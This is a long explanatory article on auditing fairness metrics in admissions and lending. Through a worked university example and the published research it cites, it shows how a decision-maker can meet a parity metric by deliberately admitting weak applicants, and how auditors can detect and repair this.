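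The method detects false explanations, so it can't catch a university that offers none. But if the university claims to admit the highest-ranked applicants in each group, the same comparison can help detect cherry-picking. That explanation would match every decision about men but only 100 of the 133 admissions of women, and the files of the other 33 women are the ones to check first.

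## Tests that reveal deliberate errors within a group

The obvious check is whether the women the university admitted do better than the women it rejected would have done, but this misses the deliberate errors even when the auditor has genuine records and an independent score. On the washed route, the university passes easily, because 80 of the 133 admitted women graduate (60 per cent), while 220 of the 867 rejected women would have graduated (25 per cent). These averages hide the errors. The 33 admitted women who were almost sure to drop out are averaged with 100 strong ones, and the 200 rejected women with even odds of graduating are averaged with 667 weaker ones.

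The university could admit five times as many women who were certain to drop out, 166 in total, and still pass. The two averages would then meet at about 30 per cent.

### Why comparing groups doesn't help

Averages across groups are misleading in a related way. The economist Gary Becker proposed the *outcome test*, which compares how often decisions turn out well for each group. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender may be holding minority applicants to a higher standard. The law in the university story is based on the same reasoning.

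Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show that this test can fail even when nobody manipulates it. Suppose police officers search any driver with at least a 10 per cent chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance, and black drivers either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance. The officers apply one standard to everyone, but their searches succeed 75 per cent of the time for white drivers and only 50 per cent for black drivers, so the outcome test wrongly suggests bias against black drivers. This problem, called *infra-marginality*, arises because the success rate is an average over everyone above the cut-off, while a double standard affects the people near it.

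Adding the search rates doesn't always solve the problem. Simoiu and her co-authors construct two situations with identical figures, in which officers search 71 per cent of "red" drivers and find contraband in 39 per cent of those searches, and search 64 per cent of "blue" drivers and find it in 44 per cent. In the first situation, officers search red drivers when the chance of finding contraband is at least 30 per cent and blue drivers when it is at least 35 per cent, so red drivers face the harsher standard. In the second, the cut-off for blue drivers drops to 25 per cent, which makes their standard the harsher one. The situations also differ in how widely risk varies among blue drivers, which the figures don't show.

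Their solution, the *threshold test*, uses search and success rates from many police departments to estimate each group's spread of risk together with the cut-off used for that group. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
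| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

In Raleigh, searches of black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16 against 13 per cent), so the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers. The threshold test put the cut-off at 6 per cent for black drivers and 9 per cent for white drivers. This suggested bias against black drivers, because a lower cut-off means that officers search on weaker evidence. The researchers can't be sure which test is right, but they find the threshold test more plausible, partly because the outcome test contradicts earlier research on traffic stops.

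The threshold test wouldn't catch the university, because it assumes a single cut-off for each group in each department. Simoiu and colleagues checked that their results held when the cut-off varied at random from stop to stop. But the university admits women from the top and bottom of its ranking and none from the middle, which is nothing like random variation around one cut-off. The test also takes considerable statistical knowledge to carry out, according to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018).

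Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose an easier test. They conclude that a group faces a higher bar only if it has both a lower selection rate and a higher success rate. They prove that this conclusion is correct under certain conditions. One is that, as the probability of success increases, the group's share of the people at that probability steadily rises or steadily falls. This held approximately in data on loans, bar exams, reoffending and police searches. They then examined 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies in 2022. Because being searched is a burden, the warning sign in this case is a higher search rate with a lower success rate. They found this pattern for Black people at 33 agencies and for Hispanic people at 32.

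This test would have exposed the university before it changed its admissions, because women then had a lower selection rate than men and a higher success rate. Admitting the 33 extra women lowered the women's success rate to 60.2 per cent. A 34th would lower it to 59.7 per cent, just below the men's rate, making the test inconclusive. The honest route also makes the test inconclusive, so an auditor couldn't use it to tell the two routes apart.

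### A second metric

To distinguish the routes, the auditor has to compare women with women. The cheapest way uses only the totals from before and after the university changed its rule:

success rate of the women added = (new graduates − old graduates) / (new admissions − old admissions)

This is (180 − 80) / (300 − 100), or 50 per cent, on the honest route and (80 − 80) / (133 − 100), or zero, on the washed route. Lowering a threshold would produce zero only if none of the women just below it could graduate, which is hard to believe when most of the women above it do.

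The calculation assumes that similar women applied in both periods and that the university still admits the 100 it would have admitted before. The auditor can't do it if the university washed its figures from the start, because there are no earlier totals. In that case the auditor can compare true positive rates or selection rates between women and men, but a gap in either can have innocent causes.

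### Inverted pairs

With a decision and an independent score for each woman, the auditor can check within-group order directly. The auditor pairs every admitted woman with every rejected woman and counts the *inverted pairs*, in which the rejected woman had the better chance of graduating. If the scores are right, the honest route has none. On the washed route, each of the 33 women forms an inverted pair with each of the 200 who had even odds, for a total of 33 × 200 = 6,600.

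There are 133 × 867 = 115,311 pairs, so about 6 per cent are inverted by roughly 50 percentage points. If the 33 also rank below everyone else the university rejected, the number of inverted pairs rises to 28,611, but most of the additional pairs involve two women who would probably both have dropped out. Baumann and colleagues point out that the degree to which a rule violates within-group order depends on how many pairs are in the wrong order. An upside-down threshold is the extreme case, because it puts every pair in the wrong order.

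The number of pairs can make a small problem look large. A single hopeless candidate admitted through a clerical error would form 200 inverted pairs with the women who had even odds. The auditor should therefore also report the number of women admitted out of order, which is 33 here.

### Selection rate by success probability

An auditor can graph the same data by sorting the women into bands by their probability of success and plotting the share admitted in each band. Gaebler and Goel call this the *risk-decision curve*. Their proof requires that the curve never falls as the probability rises, and an auditor can use that condition as a test within one group. The table assumes that the university chose its 33 women from the 50 with the lowest scores.

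| Women, by rank | Average chance of graduating | Admitted, honest route | Admitted, washed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 to 300 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 301 to 950 | About 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 951 to 1,000 | Close to zero | 0% | 66% |

If the university meets the fairness metric by admitting applicants it expects to fail, the admission rate will show a bump at the low end of the scale of predicted chances of graduating. If it instead rejects men it expects to graduate, the rate will show a dip at the high end.

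The size of the bump depends on the width of the bands. If the bottom 700 women form one band, the selection rate there is only 4.7 per cent, which might be mistaken for a few special cases. In very narrow bands, a handful of unusual decisions can produce a bump by chance. The auditor should choose two or three widths before looking at the decisions and report the results for all of them.

The graph also helps distinguish targeted selection from a lottery. If the university had drawn the 33 by lot from all 900 women it originally rejected, about seven would have come from the 200 with even odds. The chance of drawing none of them is less than one in 4,000. A lottery among only the bottom 700 would also draw none of the 200, but it would spread the extra admissions across all 700 instead of concentrating them among the last 50.

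### Distance from the ROC curve

Inverted pairs and bumps show that the order is wrong, but not how much this worsens the university's results. The auditor estimates that by comparing the results with those of a rule that fills the same number of places in rank order. Such a rule lies on the group's ROC curve (Favier and Calders, Theorem 6).

The top 133 women include the 100 already admitted, 80 of whom graduate, and 33 with about even odds of graduating, so about 96 would graduate. Only 80 of the university's 133 do, which gives a true positive rate of 26.7 per cent when the same number of places could have given 32 per cent. The comparison can also hold the number of dropouts fixed at 53, the number admitted on the washed route. Admitting women in ranked order until 53 dropouts had been admitted would take in 166 women, 113 of whom would graduate, compared with 80 on the washed route.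 On the honest route, the university is already on the curve, so neither gap exists.

This test is poor at finding small manipulations. If the university planted only three women, 80 of its 103 admitted women would graduate, compared with 81 or 82 under the ranking. The test also requires an estimate of how the rejected women would have done, and the curve's accuracy depends on the auditor's score. An admissions office with useful information that isn't in the files might choose its other students better than the score could, and those extra graduates would offset the ones it lost by admitting women it expected to fail.

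### Outcomes of the women admitted

The most demanding test takes the longest, because the auditor has to wait for the results. The auditor ranks the 133 admitted women by their independent scores at the time of admission, and later checks how the women in each part of the ranking fared and when any of them left.

None of the 33 lowest-scoring admitted women graduate. If their outcomes were independent, the auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence that their average chance of graduating was below 9 per cent. The auditor must identify these women by their scores or by the date the rule changed, never by whether they failed. Fifty-three of the admitted women drop out on the washed route, so anyone could pick out 33 of them afterwards and call them a cluster.

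The timing of dropouts gives further evidence, since the university expected the 33 to leave soon. Suppose ordinary dropouts are spread evenly over six terms and the 33 all leave in the first. Then about 36 of the 53 women who drop out (68 per cent) would leave in the first term, compared with 17 per cent of the men who drop out.

Early failure can have other causes, such as a department that treats women badly or a grant that arrives late. The auditor should check whether women with better scores in the same department also left early. Small numbers are again a problem. If the university had admitted three women expecting them to fail and all three dropped out, that would prove little, because three women who each had an even chance of finishing would all drop out one time in eight. The test also can't reveal strong applicants whom the university wrongly rejected, since they never enrolled.

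### How many files to read

Auditors often read a sample of files by hand, because a score can't show everything that influenced a decision. Suppose an auditor draws 20 of the 133 admitted women's files at random, without drawing any file twice. The chance of missing all 33 planted cases is

(100/133) × (99/132) × … × (81/114) ≈ 0.2 per cent

If the auditor might draw the same file twice, the chance is (100/133)²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. If only three of the 133 are planted, the chance of missing all three without repeats is

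(113 × 112 × 111) / (133 × 132 × 131) ≈ 61 per cent

| Planted among the 133 | Chance that 20 files miss all of them | Files needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.2% | 11 |
| 3 | 61% | 84 |

These figures assume that the university does not influence which files the auditor sees and that the auditor recognises every planted case. The second assumption is optimistic, because the auditor may mistake a planted weak file for a generous decision. If the auditor recognised only half of the planted cases, the chance of finding none of the 33 in 20 files would rise to about one in fifteen.

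The auditor also needs files from rejected women, to show that stronger candidates were available. Twenty files drawn at random from the 867 have about a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one of the 200 women whose odds were even.

Random sampling is the right way to estimate how common planted cases are, but it is slow at finding them. An auditor who has a reliable score can instead review the 20 admitted women with the lowest scores. In the example, all 20 would be planted cases. If there were only three planted cases, the auditor would probably find all of them.

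### When a calibrated score puts people in the wrong order

*On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) examines scores that are accurate on average but rank people within a group in the wrong order. A score can be calibrated for the whole population but not for each group in it, as in this constructed example.

| | Scored 40%, rejected | Scored 60%, selected |
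|---|---|---|
| Women | 12 of 20 would succeed (60%) | 10 of 20 succeed (50%) |
| Men | 28 of 80 would succeed (35%) | 50 of 80 succeed (63%) |
| Everyone | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Even when a score is calibrated and an employer selects everyone above 50, the women it rejects may be better candidates than the women it selects. Okati and her co-authors require *within-group monotonicity*, which means that in every group, people with higher scores must succeed at least as often as people with lower ones. If a score fails this requirement, their algorithm merges neighbouring score levels until the order is right, while keeping as many levels as possible.

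The researchers tested how often the problem occurs using records of about 3.2 million people from US Census surveys. They trained an ordinary model to predict who had a job, as a rough stand-in for who was qualified, and divided the model's scores into levels. A person was at risk if people in their group at some higher score level were less likely to be employed than people at their own level. With 15 levels, more than 30 per cent of non-citizens were at risk, compared with almost nobody born in the United States. Under 5 per cent of all people were at risk with ten levels or fewer, but more than 12 per cent were with 40 levels. Part of that increase may be noise, because dividing a small minority among 40 levels leaves few people in each.

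The researchers drew up shortlists that were expected to contain five qualified people, and correcting the order of the scores made these lists only slightly longer.

An auditor can use the same check on a university's scores, but it tests only the scores, not the decisions, so it misses cases where staff override a good score by hand. It also misses differences among people given the same score, so software that gave all 133 admitted women identical scores would pass.

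### Searching for badly treated subgroups

A decision-maker can also satisfy a metric for large groups while treating smaller groups within them very differently. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rule that selects all black men, all white women and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the rule selects half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women.

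Their audit searches a very large number of subgroups defined by combinations of protected characteristics, such as race and sex. It multiplies each subgroup's gap from the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population, so that tiny groups count for less. The researchers prove that finding the worst subgroup is as hard as a standard machine learning problem that has no fast solution in the worst case. Programs that usually do well on that problem can still produce useful audits.

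They demonstrated this with data on 1,994 American communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. One program trained a model while another searched for the subgroup whose false positive rate differed most, using 18 characteristics mostly related to race. The first program then adjusted the model, and the two repeated the process thousands of times. The resulting models ranged from one with a 21 per cent error rate and no measured unfairness to one with a 12 per cent error rate and an unfairness score of 0.025. A follow-up by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, found that models made fair only for single characteristics often remained substantially unfair to subgroups.

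This kind of audit searches by protected characteristics, so it would catch the university only if the 33 women shared one as well as having low scores. Suppose they were the only women admitted from the 50 female applicants over 40. That subgroup's selection rate would be 66 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for all women. But the subgroup contains only a twentieth of the women, so its weighted unfairness would be about 0.026.

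The auditor could add the success-probability bands to the list of subgroups, which would make the search equivalent to the graph of selection rates. The auditor has to fix the list in advance because, as Kearns and colleagues warn, one can accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to the group of everyone it got wrong.

### Counterfactual explanations

If software makes the decisions, an auditor can generate counterfactual explanations for the applicants it rejected. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes PreCoF (Predictive Counterfactual Fairness), which looks for bias by comparing how often each attribute changes in each group's explanations. If changing only the applicant's sex would reverse the decision, the bias is explicit. If different attributes change for women than for men, the software may be using an attribute that indirectly disadvantages one group.

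PreCoF might reveal the university's double standard, since some of the rejected women would have got in as men. It is less suited to finding the 33. Suppose the software admits women with very high or very low grades. The smallest change that would get a rejected man in is a higher grade, but for a rejected woman near the bottom it may be a lower one. Counting which attributes change would record "grades" for both, so the auditor should also record the direction of each change. An applicant who could have got in with lower grades is strong evidence that the rule doesn't select in order of merit.

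More recent methods move closer to individual decisions, though few of them target order within a group:

- *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a tool called CERTIFAI, which measures how far each person's file is from one that would get a different decision. Its creators treat wide variation within a group as a sign of unfairness to individuals. The university's honest route would also produce some variation, because some rejected women are much closer to the threshold than others.
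- *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) matches credit applicants of similar merit and checks whether a model's explanations are consistent across demographic groups. An auditor could adapt the matching to compare women with other women.
- *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) estimates how much information that stands in for a protected characteristic changed each person's score. On American income data, it raised men's scores by 7.5 points on average and lowered women's by 8. These averages matched the direction of the gap between the groups, but planted cases would show up only in the individual figures.

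*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) shows the value of individual figures by estimating how unfairly an employer's decision treated each job applicant. Most estimates were close to zero, but between 100 and 200 applicants had values around 0.6, and almost all of them had applied to be sales representatives. An average over all applicants would have diluted this cluster, just as the university's average hides the 33 women. The estimates rest on assumptions, and the researchers found that mild or moderate departures from these made little difference but severe ones could change the results substantially.

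### False alarms and how much to tolerate

Every test that uses a score will produce some false alarms. Suppose an honest university admits a woman with a 55 per cent chance of graduating and rejects another with a 45 per cent chance. If the errors in the auditor's estimates are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 points, the auditor will score the rejected woman higher 24 per cent of the time.

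The auditor can avoid most of these by counting a pair only when the rejected woman's score is higher by some minimum margin.

| True chances of the admitted and rejected woman | Looks inverted at all | Looks inverted by 30 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% (honest) | 24% | 0.2% |
| Close to zero and 50% (planted) | Nearly always | 92% |

A margin of 30 points therefore removes nearly all of the false alarms and keeps most of the real cases. It would miss a university that deliberately admitted women with a 30 per cent chance of succeeding instead of women with almost no chance, so it is worth developing a better score, which would allow a smaller margin. Okati and colleagues' algorithm has a similar allowance, a maximum violation that can differ between groups.

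Even with a margin, a large university will have some inverted pairs by chance, and one badly estimated applicant can create hundreds. The auditor can therefore compare the women with the men. If the university admits men by a simple threshold, any inverted pairs among them must come from errors in the score or from ordinary exceptions. If the score also predicts about equally well for both groups, a much higher rate of inverted pairs among women needs another explanation.

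If bias has lowered every woman's score by a tenth, as in an example from Goethals and colleagues, the women are still in the right order. A university that blames a biased score for its out-of-order selections would have to show that bias affected some women more than others, and identify which ones. Selections can also be out of order because a published procedure reverses decisions at random, or because a trial admits people by lot.

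The auditor also has to decide how much disorder is acceptable, and should do so before seeing the results. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish *certification*, which declares a violation only when the evidence is strong enough to rule out an acceptable explanation, from *screening*, which accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations. They simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 people in each. When every group was exactly at the acceptable limit, their certification method wrongly flagged at least one group in 5 per cent of audits, and their most sensitive screening method did so in 90 per cent. When every group exceeded a limit of 0.25 by 0.25, certification found 29 per cent of the violations and screening found 59 per cent.

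The same distinction applies to reading files. One planted case among 20 is a good reason to read more, but it doesn't show that the practice is common. Suppose the auditor tolerates up to 5 per cent of admissions being badly out of order, to allow for mistakes and special cases. If 5 per cent were, a random sample of 20 would include three or more such files about 8 per cent of the time, and four or more less than 2 per cent of the time, so the auditor could reasonably certify a violation at four. With 33 planted cases among the 133, a sample of 20 would almost certainly include at least one, but it would include four or more only about 79 per cent of the time.

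Results close to the limit are unreliable for other reasons too. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different numerical settings and checked whether they still passed a fairness test with a tolerance of 0.05. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the margin of error included 0.05, and in none of the 43 where it didn't. The study also left out error rates for groups with fewer than 30 people with the outcome in question or fewer than 30 without it. An auditor who compares bands of women could set a similar minimum, or use a method that adjusts to each subgroup's size, like the one in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

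Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If an honest university takes five independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it has a 23 per cent chance of failing at least one. The five tests on the university aren't independent, because most of them use the same score, and a bad score could make an honest university fail several at once. Getting the same result from a second score, built from different information or by a different method, is much better evidence than getting it from several tests that use the first score.

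## Judging intent and repairing the decision rule

An auditor's tests can show that the university admitted 33 women ahead of 200 others with much better prospects, but not why. There are five likely explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the auditor's score | A second score ranks the women differently, or the men look just as disordered | Two scores agree, and the selected women do as badly as predicted |
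| Information the auditor lacked | Notes from the time give reasons, and the women do better than their files suggest | The women do no better than their files suggest |
| Side effect of software | The documented method picks the same people when rerun | Staff chose the women by hand, or the method keeps people in order |
| Correction of bias inside the group | The records have a known fault, and the correction covers everyone affected | Nobody identified a fault before the decisions |
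| Deliberate error | Documents show that staff expected failure, and the extra admissions stop at parity | The same pattern appears where no metric applied |

In the university's case, the women's results make three of these unlikely. None of the 33 graduated, so their prospects were almost certainly as poor as the auditor's score suggested. Staff had therefore not spotted hidden promise, and the university was not correcting records that underrated the women. This reasoning fails if the women failed because the university treated them badly. The auditor can't use the results to distinguish deliberate error from a side effect of software, because both can select people who will fail.

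Results for smaller groups are rarely this clear. In the Ontario student data that McConvey and colleagues used, only 154 records belonged to students of unknown gender. Several adjustments raised the true positive rate for these students from 67 to 72 per cent. The published rates imply that only 18 of these students in the test data succeeded, so the increase reflects one more student correctly predicted to succeed.

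### Information missing from the file

Admissions staff may have learned something at an interview that they never wrote down. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a way to test for this. The auditor pairs people whose files are nearly identical and tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap their two decisions. The auditor then counts how many errors the new set of decisions would have made, and repeats the process many times:

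τ = rounds in which the swapped decisions made fewer errors / all rounds

If staff used nothing beyond the file, swapping makes no difference on average, and τ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means the real decisions beat almost all the swapped ones, so staff probably knew something useful that wasn't in the file.

The researchers applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to hospitalise patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, yet the doctors were using relevant information that the score lacked. So even if an auditor's score is more accurate than the admissions staff, the auditor can't conclude that the staff had no useful information beyond what the score uses.

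An auditor looking for cherry-picking should also watch for values near 1. Suppose a university chose between two women with matching files ten times, and each time the woman it admitted dropped out while the one it rejected graduated elsewhere. Random swapping would produce a result that bad only once in 1,024 rounds on average. The staff would seem to have had private information and used it to choose the weaker woman. The test needs outcomes for both women, so it works only where rejected applicants have comparable outcomes elsewhere.

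Forecasts written before a decision are better evidence than explanations given afterwards. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies an observer who wants to know which of two parties is better informed but sees results only for the options taken. In one version, a decision-maker accepts or rejects a series of risky projects, and an adviser makes a recommendation on each. If the adviser must commit first, the observer can identify the better-informed party by scoring each round and averaging the scores. If the adviser speaks after the decision, no such scoring system works. The model makes the extreme assumption that both parties care only about winning the comparison. But auditors also usually arrive after the decisions, which is a good reason to make staff record each applicant's estimated chance of success before they decide.

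### Side effects of software

The auditor can check a claim that software caused the pattern by rerunning the software. To do this, the auditor needs the method's name and version, its settings, the original data and the *random seed*, a number that makes a program repeat the same random choices. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) offers a standard form for describing bias-mitigation methods. One completed sheet covers a tool that fills each group's share of places by repeatedly taking the group's next-highest scorer. A university that used this tool with honest scores couldn't blame it for the 33 women, because the tool never skips a stronger woman for a weaker one.

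Some methods reverse decisions at random, so they may affect different people on each run, as Goethals and colleagues point out. Without the random seed, the auditor can compare only the overall pattern, such as whether the extra women selected are spread across the ranking.

Accidental errors may also make the metric worse. When McConvey and colleagues used group size to decide who was disadvantaged, one method widened the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students from 16 to 21 percentage points. Someone trying to fake parity would have no reason to keep that result.

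Even if a rerun reproduces the university's decisions, the university may have found the method after making them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* describes a similar problem, in which a provider of explanations claims to prefer those that change the fewest facts about a person, but secretly avoids any that mention sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten cases are consistent with the claim, but eight of the first 100 are not. The auditor should therefore ask for proof that the university's method existed before the decisions, and try it on applicants from other years.

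If the software chose the 33, the auditor still must find out what people knew. Favier and Calders warn that someone with bad intentions could defend such a rule as "theoretically optimal". The auditor should ask who set the software's goal and whether anyone reviewed the list of women. If staff noticed the pattern and kept the rule, the university can no longer call the pattern an accident.

### When bias inside a group justifies a new order

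The university's strongest innocent defence would be that its records rank women in the wrong order. Theorem 3.7 of Goethals and colleagues makes this precise. Let *p*(x) be a person's chance of success free of bias, and let *S*(x) be the score from the best possible model trained on the recorded data. The records contain no bias inside a group if, for practically every pair of its members,

if *p*(x) < *p*(x′), then *S*(x) < *S*(x′)

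By the theorem, this condition holds in every group if and only if a threshold on *S* in each group can reproduce any of the best fair decisions. A decision is "best" if no other rule recognises more future successes without recognising fewer future failures. Reordering people within a group therefore makes sense only when the condition fails.

A bias that lowers every woman's score by a tenth still ranks the women in the right order, so lowering their cut-off from 50 to 45 per cent fully corrects it. A university that says women's scores are too low in its data therefore has an argument for lowering their cut-off, but not for choosing the 33.

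Bias can also affect some members of a group more than others. Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, imagine a model that reads CVs and unfairly favours men. It can more easily recognise that an applicant is a man if he writes about himself as "he" rather than "I", so it may rank men who write "he" above men who write "I" for no good reason. Correcting this would mean changing the order of the men.

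The same thing could happen at the university to women who interrupted their schooling to care for a relative, if the score treats any break as a sign of low commitment.

| Applicant | Recorded score | Real chance of graduating |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 50% | 50% |
| Two-year break | 40% | 65% |

Any threshold that admits the woman with the break also admits the other woman. If only one place is left, the university has to change the ranking to admit the woman with the break, who is the stronger candidate.

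To demonstrate the bias, the university could look at earlier women students with a recorded score of 40 per cent. If 65 of 100 with a break had graduated, compared with 40 of 100 without one, that would be good evidence. The university should then correct the score of every applicant with a break, including men if the records underrate them too, and fix the size of the correction before seeing who benefits. About 65 per cent of the women it admits as a result should graduate. To make the same case for the 33, the university would have to name a fault that their records shared and explain why they all dropped out anyway.

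This defence also exposes a weakness in the auditor's evidence. A score built from biased records may repeat their mistakes, so an auditor who reports that women were selected out of order is assuming that the records rank them correctly. Favier and Calders call it tautological to prove that group thresholds are best by assuming that the data have the right order. The unbiased probabilities can't be observed directly either. For example, if a hostile department drives out students who have children, their low graduation rate is real but unfair, and admitting more of them won't help unless the department changes.

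### Signs of a deliberate choice

The number of extra women is a clue to how they were selected. With 32 extra dropouts, the women's success rate would have been 60.6 per cent, which rounds to 61. With 33, it is 60.2 per cent, which rounds to 60, the same as the men's. Someone who only wanted to give weak applicants a chance would have had no reason to stop there or to leave out men. But software designed to equalise the success rates would have stopped at about the same number, so the number shows only that the selection was adjusted to meet the metric, whether by a person or by software.

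Documents can show whether a person planned the errors. Staff who did so must have worked from a forecast, so the auditor should look for calculations of how each extra dropout would change the women's success rate, and for messages about how many dropouts the university needed. A lender sees repayments come in every month, so the auditor can check whether, just before a reporting date, it approves more loans to people it expects to default, and stops when the gap closes.

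However, a cluster of poor admissions in the final weeks may be normal, because many institutions fill their last places with weaker applicants. The auditor can compare the women in the cluster with men admitted in the same weeks and with women admitted before the law took effect.

How the university treated the women after they enrolled is also evidence of its intent. If it had believed they could graduate, it would probably have offered tutoring or at least checked on their progress. It is evidence of deliberate error if the university helped men with similarly low scores but ignored these women, or planned its second-year classes on the assumption that they would be gone. If it neglected all its weaker students, that suggests indifference more than a plan.

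When an auditor can't determine intent from the records, they can report the out-of-order admissions and leave the question of intent open. The university still has to repair its rule, because the women it passed over are in the same position whether or not the error was deliberate.

### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Main cost | Who gains and who loses | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores with published group thresholds | 200 extra places in the example | Women near the cut-off gain a real chance, but about half will drop out | High in the United States; limited room in the EU |
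| Restoring the order after training | Less detailed scores | People the old score misranked gain; some strong candidates lose their lead | Lower if everyone gets the same scale |
| Disclosed lottery among equals | Decisions by luck | Equal candidates get equal chances, but those who lose the draw can't improve their case | Low for one draw open to all; higher with places reserved by group |
| Changing the metric | Depends on the new target | The new target may help more women or admit more who will fail | The old requirement binds until the regulator changes it |
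| Better data on the smaller group | Time and money | Strong women with ordinary files gain; overrated women lose | Mainly privacy law |

Favier and Calders recommend applying published thresholds to well-calibrated scores. The decision-maker first builds the most reliable score it can, without a fairness target, and then openly applies its fairness policy as a separate step. Anyone can then see how much the policy changes the decisions and argue about whether it should.

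Separate thresholds for each group can still reduce the number of people selected without the fairness metric showing it. In the experiments by Goethals and colleagues on American income data, separate thresholds cut the gap in selection rates from 26 percentage points to half a point, while accuracy fell only from 80.6 to 79.3 per cent. But the share of people selected fell from 24.7 to 16.7 per cent, so part of the equality came from selecting fewer people. A university that publishes its thresholds should therefore also publish how many people it admits. Goethals and colleagues would use methods that alter the data or the training only if these improve the ranking within each group. They make exceptions where there is bias within groups, where the law forbids group thresholds, or where the decision-maker doesn't know who belongs to which group.

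If the score ranks people in the wrong order, the merging algorithm from Okati and colleagues can repair it by merging score levels. The result depends on which levels are merged, as in this example adapted from their paper, which has equal numbers of women and men at each level.

| | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who would succeed | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Men who would succeed | 20% | 60% | 20% |

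The women's low and middle levels are in the wrong order, but merging them would leave the men's rate at 40 per cent in the merged level and 20 per cent above it. Correcting that would take another merge, which would give everyone the same score. Merging the middle and high levels instead puts both groups in order and keeps two levels, with rates of 40 and 50 per cent for women and 20 and 40 per cent for men. This disadvantages the women with an 80 per cent chance, who now share a score with women at 20 per cent.

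Selecting women in rank order would not by itself equalise success rates. If the university kept the 133 places and gave them to its top-ranked women, more than 70 per cent of them would graduate, compared with 60 per cent of the men. To equalise the rates, it would still need to lower the women's threshold or change the men's.

A lottery is useful when there are more equally promising candidates than places. If the university could take only 100 of the 200 women with even odds of success, it could draw names and publish the procedure in advance. This respects the within-group order as long as the women's prospects are equal. If the university included every woman with a 20 to 60 per cent chance of success in the draw, many weaker candidates would be chosen over stronger ones.

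A different metric would be harder to fake, but meeting it might mean admitting many students who would drop out. To equalise true positive rates, the university would need to admit the top 300 women and enough of the bottom 700 to include 60 who would graduate. If it couldn't predict which of those 700 would graduate, it would have to admit about 350 of them, and about 290 would drop out. McConvey and colleagues found a similar problem with a method that pushed every group towards the same selection rate. It flagged about half of all students for help, when advisers could realistically handle between 8 and 25 per cent.

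Better data could help women without producing parity. Suppose a new aptitude test showed that the 200 women who seemed to have even odds of graduating were 100 with an 80 per cent chance and 100 with a 20 per cent chance. If the university gave 100 extra places to the first group, it would gain 80 graduates instead of 50. But the women's success rate would stay at 80 per cent, so the gap with men would remain. More elaborate calculations can't replace missing data. When McConvey and colleagues fitted a separate adjustment for each gender category, the results for students of unknown gender didn't change, because there were too few of them to learn from.

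This university's natural first step is to use one threshold for women and men, which is also the safest choice legally in the United States. If success rates still differ afterwards, it should raise this with the regulator.

### What an audit report should state

Alongside the final success rate, an audit report should give three figures that separate sound decisions from deliberate errors.

| | Honest route | Washed route |
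|---|---|---|
| Success rate among admitted women | 60% | 60% |
| Extra women admitted | 200 | 33 |
| Graduates among the extra women | 100 | 0 |
| Women rejected despite much better prospects than someone admitted | 0 | 200 |

The report should also state:

- how well the auditor's score predicts for women, and what difference in scores the auditor decided in advance to count as a violation;
- whether the auditor could reproduce the decisions from a method that existed before them;
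- what evidence the auditor found for each of the five explanations, and which remain possible;
- which figures are estimates, especially the outcomes of rejected applicants;
- how any proposed repair would change the numbers of graduates and dropouts, as well as the gap.

A finding on the university might read as follows, with invented documents and dates.

> The success rate among admitted women fell from 80 to 60 per cent, matching the men's, because the university admitted 33 extra women, none of whom graduated. Both the university's original predictions and the auditor's independent score placed all 33 among the lowest 50 of 1,000 female applicants. The university rejected 200 women with about an even chance of graduating. When the auditor reran the admissions software with its original data and settings, the software selected women in rank order and did not select the 33. Staff had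 added them by hand on 14 and 15 May. A spreadsheet from 13 May forecasts the women's success rate for different numbers of extra dropouts and highlights 33. The interview notes give no other reason for choosing these women. The university gave tutors to men with similar scores but not to the 33 women. The auditor concludes that the university selected them because it expected them to fail. The evidence does not show who approved the plan. The prospects of the 200 rejected women are estimates, but a second score built from school records gave similar results. The university should correct its statement to the regulator, offer the 33 women help to resume their studies, invite the 200 to reapply, and publish the threshold it will use for each group.

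Without the spreadsheet and the rerun, the auditor could still report that the university admitted 33 women out of order, but not whether staff or software had chosen them.
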